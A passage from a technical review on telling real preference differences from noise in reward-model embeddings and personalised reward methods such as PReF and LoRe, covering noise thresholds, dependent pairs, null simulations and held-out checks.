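None of these assumptions is convincing for pooled difference vectors with a smooth power-law spectrum. Publishing the whole spectrum would be better than choosing one of the counts.

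A more promising approach is to measure the noise. In *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026) did this for training gradients. They split each batch in two, computed a gradient from each half, and took half the difference. This cancels the signal, which both halves share, and leaves a remainder with the same covariance as the noise in the full batch. They used only the total variance of this remainder, along with an edge for isotropic noise that they describe as approximate, but the remainder could also be used to estimate the full covariance.

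A reward model always gives the same text the same vector, so pooled embeddings need another kind of repetition. An analyst could sample two responses from one chatbot to the same prompt and treat the covariance of the difference between their embeddings as noise. A direction would count as signal only if, for example, responses from different chatbots varied more along it than repeated responses from one chatbot did. For individual preferences, repeated choices by one person can be used to estimate the noise.

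Directions below a threshold may still matter. Chaitanya and colleagues found that 94% to 97% of the directions in one model's training updates fell below their noise edge, yet together those directions agreed with a gradient computed from separate data. Li and colleagues found something similar in OLMo-2-7B's embeddings. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5% when they kept only the ten largest directions, but was 96.6% when they removed those ten and kept the rest. A developer who kept only the largest directions could therefore lose most of what the embedding encodes about the answers.

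### Four responses, six pairs, three independent differences

Dependence between rows is easier to correct, because the analyst often knows its source. Suppose a dataset has 2,730 prompts with four responses each, and people compare every pair of responses to a prompt. Each prompt gives six pairs, so there are 16,380 difference vectors. With 4,096 dimensions, the aspect ratio appears to be 0.25 and the noise edge 2.25.

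But the six differences for a prompt are not independent. Anyone who knows x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₄ can work out the other three by addition. To find the true edge, suppose each response embedding contains independent noise with variance 1/2 in every coordinate, so that each difference has variance 1. For any four vectors with average x̄,

Σᵢ<ⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ = 4 Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

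For example, the six squared differences between pairs of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 56. The squared deviations of the four numbers from their average, 3, add up to 14.

The four deviations always sum to zero, so only three of them are free to vary. We can replace them with three independent noise vectors,

v₁ = x₁ − x₂

v₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)/√3

v₃ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3x₄)/√6,

each of which has variance 1 in every coordinate. The sum over the six pairs equals 2(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ). Dividing by six gives the average of vvᵀ over the three vectors. The matrix E[zzᵀ] computed from 16,380 pairs is therefore exactly the one that 8,190 independent vectors would give. The true aspect ratio is 0.50, and pure noise reaches (1 + √0.50)² = 2.91.

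With pure noise, an analyst who put the edge at 2.25 instead of 2.91 would report about 290 of the 4,096 eigenvalues as real. Ordinary parallel analysis would do worse. It shuffles each column separately, which removes the correlations between rows as well as those between columns, so the null data have an edge of 2.25. If the analyst compared each eigenvalue with the null eigenvalue of the same rank, they would count roughly 1,500 directions as real.

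The effective sample size is easy to calculate when people compare every pair. With m prompts and K responses to each, it is m(K − 1). For other designs, a useful approximation is

n_eff = n² / Σᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ²,

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the noise in rows i and j. In the example, each pair shares a response with four of the other five pairs for that prompt, and the correlation with each of those four is either 1/2 or −1/2. The formula gives 6² / (6 × (1 + 4 × 1/4)) = 3 independent differences per prompt, which is exact in this case. In general it matches the width of the bulk, and gives the edge only approximately.

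The simplest correction is to keep all the pairs and use the effective sample size in the formulas. An analyst who wants independent rows can replace the six differences with v₁, v₂ and v₃, or keep only pairs that share no response.

| Rows per prompt | Independent rows | Noise edge | Smallest detectable θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pairs, wrongly treated as independent | 16,380 assumed | 2.25 assumed, 2.91 in fact | 0.50 assumed, 0.71 in fact |
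| v₁, v₂ and v₃ | 8,190 | 2.91 | 0.71 |
| Two pairs with no shared response | 5,460 | 3.48 | 0.87 |
| One pair | 2,730 | 4.95 | 1.22 |

Keeping one pair per prompt is safe, but it raises the detection threshold by about 70% compared with using v₁, v₂ and v₃.

For parallel analysis, the analyst can shuffle prompts independently in each column, keeping each prompt's six values together. This preserves the dependence between pairs from the same prompt and breaks the links between coordinates, so the null edge rises to 2.91. Flipping signs also works if all six of a prompt's values in a column flip together.

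A cluster bootstrap, which draws whole prompts at random with replacement, can show how much the direction of a strong spike varies from sample to sample. But it exaggerates the noise edge because it uses some prompts several times and others not at all. In the example, resampled pure noise would reach about 4.8.

More comparisons between the same responses would not lower the edge of 2.91. Similarly, in the earlier fixed-vocabulary example based on Seddik, a signal has to be at least 0.21 times as strong as the noise to be detectable, even with unlimited text. New prompts and responses do add information. Asking five more people to judge an existing pair can reveal a lot about those people, but it only adds copies of the same difference vector.

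Responses also depend on one another across prompts. Ke and colleagues note that data from K₀ clusters have K₀ − 1 spikes (large eigenvalues). If twelve chatbots with different styles wrote the responses, up to eleven spikes could reflect which chatbot wrote what. The corresponding directions are real features of the embeddings, so correcting the sample size doesn't remove them. The analyst can test for them by subtracting each chatbot's average embedding before taking differences and seeing which spikes disappear.

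In very large datasets, reused responses matter much less than correlated coordinates. Halving the effective sample size for 550,000 pairs would raise the isotropic edge from 1.18 to 1.26, which is a small change when the largest eigenvalue may be hundreds of times the average.

### Long vectors, heavy tails and outlier coordinates

Noise can also exceed the isotropic edge if some difference vectors are much longer than others, like the noisier rows in Hong and colleagues' example. Fan and colleagues point out that differences in scale between rows can break the Marchenko-Pastur law even when the covariance is the identity matrix.

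With 16,384 independent rows and 4,096 dimensions, the edge is 2.25, and a single difference vector more than 1.7 times the typical length produces an eigenvalue above it. A vector three times the typical length produces an eigenvalue of about 3.4. One response that repeats a phrase hundreds of times, or switches to another language, could therefore add what looks like a preference direction to the spectrum. Reading the responses with the most extreme scores along each direction is a quick way to catch this.

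The usual remedy is to rescale every difference vector to the same length. This changes almost nothing when the noise is isotropic, and it restores the usual edge of the noise spectrum when the rows differ only in scale. When the dataset reuses responses, it makes more sense to divide all the differences for a prompt by that prompt's overall spread, which preserves the relation between its six pairs. Rescaling gives a pair of nearly identical responses as much influence as a pair of very different ones, so the analyst should report the spectrum before and after rescaling.

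Heavy tails in individual coordinates cause a subtler problem. Jha simulated outlier-prone noise using Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a finite fourth moment. The usual edge is therefore still correct for very large datasets, but real samples approach it slowly. Shuffling keeps the extreme values, which raises the null eigenvalues and can hide weak factors. Rank PA limits this effect.

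Some embeddings also have a few coordinates with far more variance than the rest, which researchers call rogue dimensions. Suppose three of 4,096 coordinates have a variance of 500 and the others have a variance of 1. PCA will return three eigenvalues near 500 even if no two coordinates are related. Ordinary parallel analysis will probably stop before it reaches any smaller factor, because its null data contain the same three coordinates and its first cut-off is therefore also near 500. Random rotations don't solve this, because they turn the three coordinates into three ordinary-looking spikes.

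Standardising, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, removes these eigenvalues. But the analysis then finds which coordinates vary together, rather than which directions vary most. If one of the three coordinates encoded response length, standardising would shrink its variance to match the others, and length might not be counted even if it decided most people's choices.

The result also depends on the choice of axes, as it does in parallel analysis. For the four difference vectors from the first section, standardising changes the eigenvalues from 9 and 1 to 1.8 and 0.2, so the first direction still dominates. If the axes lie along the eigenvectors, standardising makes both eigenvalues exactly 1, and the difference between the two directions disappears.

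Before standardising, an analyst should therefore list the coordinates with the largest variances and check what they encode, for example by correlating them with response length and language. If an outlier coordinate doesn't correlate with anything recognisable and doesn't help predict choices, removing it does less damage than rescaling all 4,096.

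## Testing whether people differ, and in how many directions

The spectrum of pooled difference vectors barely depends on who chose what, so no correction to it can reveal whether people disagree. To find that out, an analyst needs a model of how people's rewards differ, and needs to know how much people would seem to differ even if they all wanted the same thing.

### Shared base rewards and personal weights

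Many methods for personalising reward models use a structure called reward factorisation. Everyone shares J base rewards b₁, b₂ and so on, each of which scores a response. Person i has a weight aᵢⱼ for each base reward, and their own reward is the weighted sum

rᵢ(x, y) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ bⱼ(x, y).

If b₁ scores brevity and b₂ scores formality, someone with weights (2, −1) likes short, informal answers.

When each of the J base rewards is a linear head on the same embedding, with weight vector vⱼ, person i's preference vector is wᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Everyone's vector lies in the same J-dimensional space, so the true between-user covariance has at most J nonzero eigenvalues, one for each direction in which people differ.

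That number can be smaller than J. If everyone had the same taste, the model would still need one base reward, but there would be no directions of difference. LoRe, a 2025 method by Avinandan Bose and co-authors, requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so J base rewards allow at most J − 1 directions of difference. LoRe needs two base rewards to represent people who like long answers and people who dislike them, while a method that allows negative weights needs only one, as Eldagla and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data.

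The base rewards are not unique. If we replace brevity and formality with their sum and difference, and adjust everyone's weights to match, every score stays the same. The data can therefore determine the space that the base rewards span, but not a particular set of base rewards within it.

### PReF and the elbow at six

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduced a method called PReF that learns the base rewards from choices. It works as follows:

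1. Put the choices in a users-by-pairs matrix, with 1 if the user picked the first response and 0 if they picked the second.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix and keep the J largest components. This gives each user a starting set of weights and each pair a starting set of scores.
3. Train a small language model to predict those scores from the text, so that it can score new responses.
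4. Adjust the model and the users' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, with a penalty on large weights.

For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the J weights, which takes 10 to 20 choices. It selects the pairs for which the predicted answer is most uncertain. In tests, 15 pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

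Shenfeld and colleagues varied J, the number of base rewards, on PRISM, giving the method 40 choices from each new user. Predictions improved as J rose to about six, but only slightly beyond that. The eigenvalues of the choice matrix also stop falling steeply at around the sixth. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using this bend, known as an elbow, to choose J.

The labels behind the elbow came from a language model, so the elbow doesn't by itself show that people's preferences vary in about six ways. Users in the original PRISM data share no prompts, so a choice matrix built from those data would allow almost no comparison between them. Shenfeld and colleagues instead had GPT-4o play the 1,500 participants, using profiles that listed their demographics, values and ratings of eight qualities such as factuality and creativity. They kept 2,262 controversial prompts and had another model rewrite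 a response to each one to suit a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4o then judged each pair of responses in the role of 50 participants, producing about 110,000 labels, or 3% of the full matrix.

*PRISM-X* (2026), which re-recruited PRISM participants, describes this kind of role-play as the typical way to simulate users. Role-play is a reasonable way to test software when real data are missing, but the elbow then measures how many ways GPT-4o's answers vary across these profiles, which could be more or fewer than the ways the participants differ. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on simulated users for many experiments, and call for a large dataset in which many people judge the same pairs.

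The number six would be hard to interpret even with human labels. Finding an elbow doesn't involve comparing the components with noise. The published algorithm also doesn't subtract each pair's average, so at least one large component probably reflects what users have in common. The point where predictions stop improving also depends on the number of choices per user, here 40, because extra weights help only if there are enough choices to estimate them.

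Economists have found that the apparent number of directions depends on how much data each person provides. In *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, Seror (2026) measured how often 686 people's choices between lotteries fitted together in one consistent group. With one choice per person, the largest axis of difference was four times as strong as the next. With more choices per person, several axes of similar strength appeared.

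Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF estimated the person's weights from the first 15 choices, using base rewards learned from simulated users. The last 15 comparisons paired GPT-4o's ordinary answer with a revision that PReF had picked for that person. Volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

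This is good evidence that the volunteers liked the revisions, but weaker evidence that their preferences differed. If nearly everyone preferred, say, a more engaging style, PReF could have beaten the ordinary answer by picking engaging revisions for everyone. A better test would compare a revision picked for the volunteer with one picked for somebody else.

A later comparison suggests that PReF can fit its training users too closely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested PReF on a benchmark with very diverse simulated users. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices correctly for training users, but only 81.1% for new users. A single shared reward model predicted about 90% correctly for both groups.

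### How small a disagreement a choice matrix can reveal

If many people do judge the same pairs, the spiked model gives a clear threshold for detecting a direction. Suppose 200 users judge the same 1,000 pairs, and we code their choices as +1 and −1. If every choice is a fair coin toss, each entry has mean 0 and variance 1. The aspect ratio is 1,000/200 = 5, so noise eigenvalues reach about (1 + √5)² ≈ 10.5. A direction is detectable if its excess variance θ is above √5 ≈ 2.24.

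Now suppose the users form two equal camps that lean in opposite directions on m of the pairs. If a camp picks its favoured response 52% of the time, its average entry is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 in size. Call this average ε. Each affected pair adds ε² to the variance along the split, so θ = mε², and the split is detectable when

ε > √(2.24/m).

If the split affects all 1,000 pairs, ε has to be above 0.047, which corresponds to choice probabilities of about 52% and 48%. If it affects only 50 pairs (5%), ε has to be above 0.21, which corresponds to about 61% and 39%. In practice, the split has to be slightly stronger to pass the 99% Tracy-Widom threshold about half the time, with probabilities of 53% and 47% if it affects all the pairs, and 62% and 38% if it affects 5% of them.

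No single pair would reveal a split as weak as the one in the first result. Even an analyst who knew each user's camp would expect a difference of about 5 percentage points between the camps on each pair, with a standard error of 7. The spectrum can reveal the split without camp labels because it combines all 1,000 pairs. If the probabilities were 55/45 on every pair, the top component would also put about 99% of users in the right camp.

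A disagreement over a few pairs is much harder to find, even if people feel strongly about it. If 5% of a dataset's prompts concern religion, people could split 60/40 on those prompts with no visible effect on the largest eigenvalue. An analyst who suspects such a split in advance can decompose those 50 pairs separately. The aspect ratio then falls to 0.25 and the threshold for θ to 0.5, so a 55/45 split would be enough to detect. If the camps are unequal in size, the shifts must be larger to be detected, especially when one camp is a small minority.

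Missing choices also raise the threshold. In a matrix the size of the simulated PRISM data (1,500 users and 2,262 pairs), with about 3% of the entries filled and the rest set to zero, a split that affects every pair has to reach about 56/44 to be detectable. If every entry were filled, about 51/49 would be enough.

The noise varies between pairs because people agree more on some pairs than on others. When 90% of people pick the same response, the variance of a ±1 entry is 0.36, compared with 1 for an even split. The analyst can estimate this variance from the choices, so biwhitening suits choice data better than it suits embeddings.

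A single direction of difference can also produce more than one large eigenvalue. Reward factorisation limits the number of components in the score gaps, but σ, which turns the gaps into probabilities, flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose people differ in one direction only, with equal numbers having weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the responses in each pair differ along that direction by −2, −0.5, 0.5 or 2. With 200 users and 1,000 pairs, the choice matrix has a second component with θ of about 7, more than three times the detection threshold. That component separates people with strong preferences from those with mild ones. The final step of PReF avoids this problem because it fits score gaps, but the elbow comes from the choice matrix.

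### When users judge different pairs

If people write their own prompts, they don't share a set of pairs, so the analyst has to compare their estimated preference vectors instead. Separating real differences from estimation error is then much like separating inherited differences between families from other variation within them in genetics.

Fan, Johnstone and Sun (2018), in *Spiked Covariances and Principal Components Analysis in High-Dimensional Random Effects Models*, worked out what happens to the spectrum in such cases. In their simplest model, measurement j from group i is

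yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the group's own deviation and εᵢⱼ varies between measurements within a group. The deviations αᵢ have covariance Σ₁ and the within-group terms have covariance Σ₂. They call this a random-effects model because it treats the groups as random draws from a population. For preferences, each group would be a user, and the two measurements could be preference vectors fitted to two halves of that user's choices. The between-user covariance is then Σ₁.

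The classical way to estimate Σ₁ is to subtract the variation within groups from the variation between them. With two measurements per group, the estimate is

(B − W)/2,

where B is the between-group mean square and W is the within-group mean square. This is essentially the covariance between the first measurements and the second. Their errors are independent, so each entry of the matrix is correct on average. With many dimensions, however, the eigenvalues can still be badly wrong.

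Fan and colleagues illustrate this with 300 groups of two and 300 traits. The groups differ in only one direction, with variance 6. Within groups, the variance is 30 along a second direction, 60 degrees from the first, and 1 in every direction perpendicular to the second. The true Σ₁ has one nonzero eigenvalue, but the estimate has three outside the bulk, near 7.2, 2.5 and −3.7 by their approximate formula. An analyst who counted the positive outliers would report two directions of difference instead of one. The estimate's leading eigenvector also tilts towards the direction of large within-group variation.

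The extra eigenvalues come from chance correlations. The two measurements have independent errors, but in a finite sample the large error along one direction will correlate slightly with the errors in all the other directions. Each correlation is small, but with I groups and d dimensions they add up to a pair of false eigenvalues near

±√(θd/(2I)),

where θ is the excess variance of the error along its main direction and the rest of the noise has variance 1. With θ = 29 and 300 groups and traits, this gives ±3.8 even if the groups don't differ at all. With 941 users and 4,096 dimensions, it gives about ±8. A real covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues, so a large negative one is a useful warning that estimation error has leaked into the result.

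### Removing the leaked variation

Fan and colleagues correct the problem by changing how much within-group variation they subtract. They consider every combination a₁B + a₂W and prove that each of its outlying eigenvalues is close to an eigenvalue of

t₁Σ₁ + t₂Σ₂,

where t₁ and t₂ depend on the combination, the noise levels and the eigenvalue itself. In the classical estimate, t₂ is generally not zero for these eigenvalues, so they depend partly on Σ₂. The correction looks for combinations where t₂ is zero:

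1. Try many values of a₁ and a₂, with a₁² + a₂² = 1.
2. For each combination, find the eigenvalues λ that lie clearly above the noise bulk.
3. Compute t₁ and t₂ for each λ, and keep those for which t₂ is zero.
4. Estimate the true eigenvalue of Σ₁ as λ/t₁, and use the matching eigenvector as the estimated direction.

The next table gives average results from their simulations with the within-group variation described above. The "false tilt", which should be zero, is the part of the leading eigenvector that points towards the within-group direction and at right angles to the true one.

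| Groups and traits | True eigenvalue | Classical estimate | Corrected estimate | False tilt, classical | False tilt, corrected | How often the correction finds a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 300 | 2 | 4.59 | 2.67 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 70% |
| 300 and 300 | 6 | 7.28 | 6.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 150 and 600 | 2 | 8.79 | 5.15 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 22% |
| 150 and 600 | 6 | 10.57 | 6.28 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 100% |

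The correction works well for strong differences but often misses weak ones. When it does detect a weak difference, the estimate is too large, because only the larger estimates pass. The corrected eigenvector is still noisy, but the noise is no longer biased toward a particular direction. When the groups didn't differ and the largest within-group variance was 30, the method still reported a false direction in 18% of simulations with 300 groups. Fan and colleagues suggest requiring a wider gap from the bulk to reduce such errors.

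Applying this to preference vectors is difficult because the method assumes isotropic noise apart from a few spikes, and errors in people's preference vectors are unlikely to have that form. An analyst who fits 4,096 weights to a few hundred choices has to penalise each person's deviation from the shared weights heavily. The estimated deviation is then roughly proportional to the average of

(c − p) q,

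where q is the embedding of the first response minus that of the second, c is 1 if the person picked the first response and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the shared reward gave to that choice. If everyone shares the same reward, this average is pure error, and its covariance is proportional to E[p(1 − p)qqᵀ]. When most choices are close to 50/50, that is about a quarter of E[zzᵀ], the covariance of the pooled difference vectors.

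The errors in people's preference vectors therefore have nearly the same steeply declining spectrum as the responses. If responses vary most in length, estimated preferences for length will vary most between people, even if everyone feels the same way about length. The formula for isotropic noise would count this variation as a real difference between people.

### A null in which everyone shares one reward

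An analyst can get around this by simulating a population with no differences and running it through the same analysis:

1. Fit one shared reward to everyone's choices. Check on held-out choices that its probabilities are accurate, so that the first response wins about 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance.
2. Keep every user's pairs exactly as they are.
3. For each pair, simulate a choice using the shared reward's probability for the first response.
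4. Run the whole analysis on the simulated choices. Refit the shared reward and every user's deviation with the same penalties, then compute the between-user spectrum.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 19 times. If the largest real eigenvalue exceeds all 19 simulated ones, reject the hypothesis of a single shared reward at roughly the 5% level.
6. To test for a second direction, add the first one to the model, give each user an estimated weight on it, and simulate from that. Compare the second real eigenvalue with the second simulated one, and continue until a direction fails.

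Statisticians call this kind of simulation a parametric bootstrap. Its parts are standard, but combining them for preference data is a proposal, not an established test. Its main advantage is that the simulated data have the same embeddings, reused responses and number of choices per user as the real data, so the analyst doesn't need a formula for the noise or a flat stretch in the spectrum.

The test depends heavily on the shared reward. If the reward is overconfident, the simulated choices will be too predictable and their eigenvalues too small. The noise variance from each choice is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice but about 0.05 when p is 95%. A reward that gave 95% to even choices would therefore understate the noise variance by a factor of about five, and the analyst would find differences that don't exist.

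The shared reward also has to be flexible enough to represent the preferences people have in common. Suppose everyone wants short answers to factual questions and long answers when they ask for a story, but some users only ask factual questions and others only ask for stories. If the shared reward can't represent this rule, the first group will seem to dislike length and the second to like it. The simulated choices won't reproduce this pattern, so the test will show a disagreement about length among people who agree completely. Repeating the test with a more flexible shared reward, or within a single type of prompt, would help rule this out.

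### Why shuffling users is not enough

A simpler null would keep every choice and shuffle which users made them. This works if any user could have been assigned any pair. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly tests whether groups of annotators disagree about a comment by reassigning annotators to groups at random, which makes sense because they all judged the same comments.

Shuffling fails when people write their own prompts. Suppose half the users ask only for code and half only for poems, and everyone prefers code with comments and poems that rhyme. The code users' choices provide no data on rhyme, so a fit that shrinks unsupported weights towards zero gives these users a weight of about 1 on comments and 0 on rhyme. The poetry users get 0 on comments and about 1 on rhyme. The estimated vectors therefore form two clusters, although everyone has the same taste.

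After shuffling, each simulated user has a mix of code and poetry choices, so all of them get similar weights on both qualities. The clusters disappear, the simulated eigenvalues become much smaller, and the test reports a difference between people when only their prompts differ. The shared-reward null avoids this error because each simulated user keeps their own prompts. The simulated coders still have a weight of 0 on rhyme, and the simulated eigenvalue is as large as the real one.

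### People who differ only in scale

Two people's preference vectors can really differ even if they prefer the same responses. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which everyone has the same reward but annotators differ in how closely their choices follow it. Person i's preference vector is then βᵢw̄, where w̄ is the shared vector and βᵢ is a positive number. If one response scores 1 higher than another under the shared reward, someone with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time and someone with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. Both usually pick the same response, but they differ in consistency or strength of feeling.

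The between-user covariance in this model is Var(β) w̄w̄ᵀ, which has one nonzero eigenvalue, along the shared direction. A test of the largest eigenvalue could correctly detect that people's vectors differ even though everyone ranks the responses identically. The analyst can avoid counting this as disagreement by removing the part of each person's vector that lies along w̄ before computing the spectrum, or by giving each simulated user their own β in the shared-reward null. Removing the shared direction would also hide anyone whose tastes are exactly the reverse of everyone else's, so the analyst should first check for negative weights along it.

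*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, tests the null hypothesis that all participants lean the same way on each of 17 comparisons, though some may lean more strongly than others. The best-fitting of the 2¹⁷ possible patterns of leanings still fitted far worse than a model in which people could lean in different directions (p < 0.001), so those participants differed in more than the strength of their leanings.

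Ratings add another kind of difference, because people use rating scales differently. One person may give most responses a score between 70 and 90, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for this by modelling person i's rating of a response as

ratingᵢ = slopeᵢ × r + offsetᵢ + noise,

where r is the score from a shared reward model. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It fits a slope and an offset to each person's ratings, then moves both towards the population average. The fitted slope keeps a share τ²/(τ² + V) of its distance from the average, where τ² is the true variance of slopes between people and V is the error variance of that person's slope. If these are equal, the slope moves halfway. Raj estimates τ² by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the fitted slopes, the same idea as subtracting within-group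 variation in the random-effects model, but in one dimension.

Raj tested this on the PRISM ratings of 1,394 people, which run from 0 to 100. Giving each person their own slope and offset, rather than using one pair for everyone, reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. But the accuracy of predicting which of two responses a person would rate higher was 68.34% either way. This follows from the model, because the offset cancels when one rating is subtracted from another, and a positive slope can't change which is higher. Only one of the 1,394 slopes was negative.

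Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting only these reduced the error by 7.5%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The improvement from offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward scores, so it did not depend on which responses people liked. The model gives each person only a slope and an offset on a single shared reward, so it cannot represent disagreement in any other direction, and these results do not show that the participants agreed.

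Differences in how people use a rating scale can easily look like differences in taste. *PEARL* (2026) computes each PRISM participant's average rating of each of 21 language models. For every model, these averages have a standard deviation of more than 13 points across participants, which the paper describes as preference heterogeneity. Some of that spread may reflect real differences in preference, but it would also arise if some people rated more generously than others or wrote different prompts. Subtracting each person's average rating across all the models would remove the effect of generosity. Converting the ratings into choices between pairs also removes it, but people may still differ in how much their ratings change with how much they like a response, and this can make some people's choices more predictable than others'.

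## Checking surviving directions against held-out choices and planted signals

A direction can have a large eigenvalue without helping to predict what anyone will choose next. To test whether it helps, an analyst needs choices that were not used to find it. Two methods for fitting personal rewards, LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition, illustrate most of the useful checks. The researchers who developed Reward Basis Decomposition also reran LoRe and found that an error had inflated LoRe's results.

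### LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use the 4,096-dimensional embeddings of an existing reward model unchanged. They fit a set of shared base rewards and each person's weights together, minimising the logistic loss on everyone's choices. For a new person, they fit only the weights. They choose the number of base rewards, between 2 and 50, by cross-validation.

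On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices correctly, while a single linear head trained on everyone's choices (the "monolithic model") predicted 62.5%. LoRe did equally well for the 643 people whose choices had shaped the base rewards and for 643 new people, even though it had fewer than four training examples per person on average.

Eldagla and colleagues also use shared base rewards, but split each person's weights in two. Person i's preference vector is

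wᵢ = V(ā + δᵢ),

where the columns of V are the base rewards' weight vectors, ā is the same for everyone and δᵢ is that person's deviation. Unlike in LoRe, weights can be negative. The fit minimises

average of −log σ(z·wᵢ) + λ₁|Vā|² + λ₂ × (average of |Vδᵢ|²),

so the two penalties control the shared and personal parts separately. Vā is the shared direction. Setting every δᵢ to zero leaves one reward for everyone, and the resulting change in accuracy is what the personal terms contribute.

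They applied both methods to embeddings from one reward model, after correcting LoRe's code. On the Community Alignment data, LoRe ranked 99.5% of training pairs correctly but only 61% of held-out pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition ranked 72.5% of training pairs and 67% of held-out pairs correctly. The original reward model ranked 64% of held-out pairs correctly. LoRe had mostly memorised its training pairs, so its base rewards reflected those pairs rather than people's tastes.

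### Holding out prompts and people

Splitting the data at random by pair makes the held-out test too easy. Suppose people compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and the training set shows that A beat B and B beat C. A model can then predict that A beats C by memorizing which responses won, without learning anything about why they won.

Overlap can also arise between versions of a dataset. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a personalised reward model on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images. Of the 18,391 test pairs in its second version, 10,587 overlapped with the first version's training and validation data, which an earlier model had used. They therefore reported results on the remaining pairs separately.

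Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so all the pairs from a turn stayed together. Other turns from the same conversation could still be in the training set, so holding out entire conversations would be stricter.

Holding out people tests whether a shared reward works for strangers. Raj trained a pooled reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants, and it got 64.0% of pairs right for 278 others, which shows that the shared reward does work for new people. This can't test personal weights, because the model has none for the new participants. To test personal weights, an analyst has to fit them to some of a new person's choices and predict the rest.

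Eldagla and colleagues did this for 60 new people, after fitting the base rewards and shared direction to 140 others. The shared direction alone was 66.6% accurate.

| Pairs from each new person | Accuracy after adapting | Change from the shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

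Adapting never beat the shared direction. With only five pairs, the personal weights mostly fitted noise.

The personal terms didn't help people in the training data either. Removing them made almost no difference to accuracy on Community Alignment (−0.0007 ± 0.0019). An overly strong penalty on the personal terms could explain this, but they still made no difference when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty. They also didn't help the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each.

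Differences this small are easy to confuse with random variation in fitting. In the same study, changing the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 points, while changing the penalty setting moved it by about 0.1, so Eldagla and colleagues gave every setting the same starting values. Sampling error also matters, and it depends on how often two versions of a model make different predictions, since only those pairs can separate their accuracies. If they disagree on 2% of 9,010 held-out pairs, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.02/9,010), or 0.15 points. The error will be larger if the disagreements cluster in a few people, so resampling whole people is safer than resampling single pairs.

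### Using another person's direction

A personalised model may beat a pooled one because it has more parameters or a better training procedure. Scoring each person's held-out choices with a direction fitted to someone else removes this advantage, because both directions come from the same model. If a person's own direction predicts their choices no better than the other person's does, it contains nothing useful about that person.

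Eldagla and colleagues found that people's own directions had an advantage of about 0 percentage points on both PRISM and Community Alignment. On simulated users with deliberately different tastes, the advantage averaged 40 percentage points.

A user's own direction may predict their choices better than another user's direction does, even when both have the same taste. In the earlier example, everyone has the same taste, but some users ask only for code and others only for poems. A coder's own direction would still predict their choices better than a poetry user's would. The fairest comparison is therefore with the direction of someone who asks for similar things.

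Benchmarks of personal preference need a similar control. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one response that met a user's stated criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the two responses similar scores for general quality, though they rated the one that met the criteria somewhat more helpful. Gemini-3-Flash picked that response in 72% to 76% of cases without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues think this is partly because personal criteria overlap with what people generally like. A score of 70% on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about individuals.

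### Scrambled labels and the formatting error

Another check is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and fit the model again, which should reduce held-out accuracy to 50%. When Eldagla and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, and the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original. But the fitted weights ā were nearly as long as before, at 1.124 compared with 1.136 on Community Alignment, so large weights are not evidence of a real preference.

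The error in LoRe's code shows that the timing of the swap matters. The released preprocessing stored each chosen response as text and each rejected response as a list. Converting the list back to text added brackets, quotation marks and commas, so a model could pick the winner in every pair by looking for the response without brackets.

After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, the same as the original reward model's. They also found that the code had taken its reference direction from an internal layer instead of the reward head. Bose and colleagues told them privately that the preprocessing error had affected the published numbers. The published PRISM accuracy was 71%, not 98%, so the published experiments may have differed from the released code in other ways.

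The brackets direction would pass almost every test, even though it has nothing to do with what anyone prefers. It adds a similar shift to every difference vector, so it would produce a large eigenvalue in E[zzᵀ], above the noise thresholds. It also predicts held-out choices for new prompts and new people, and separate samples would give nearly the same direction.

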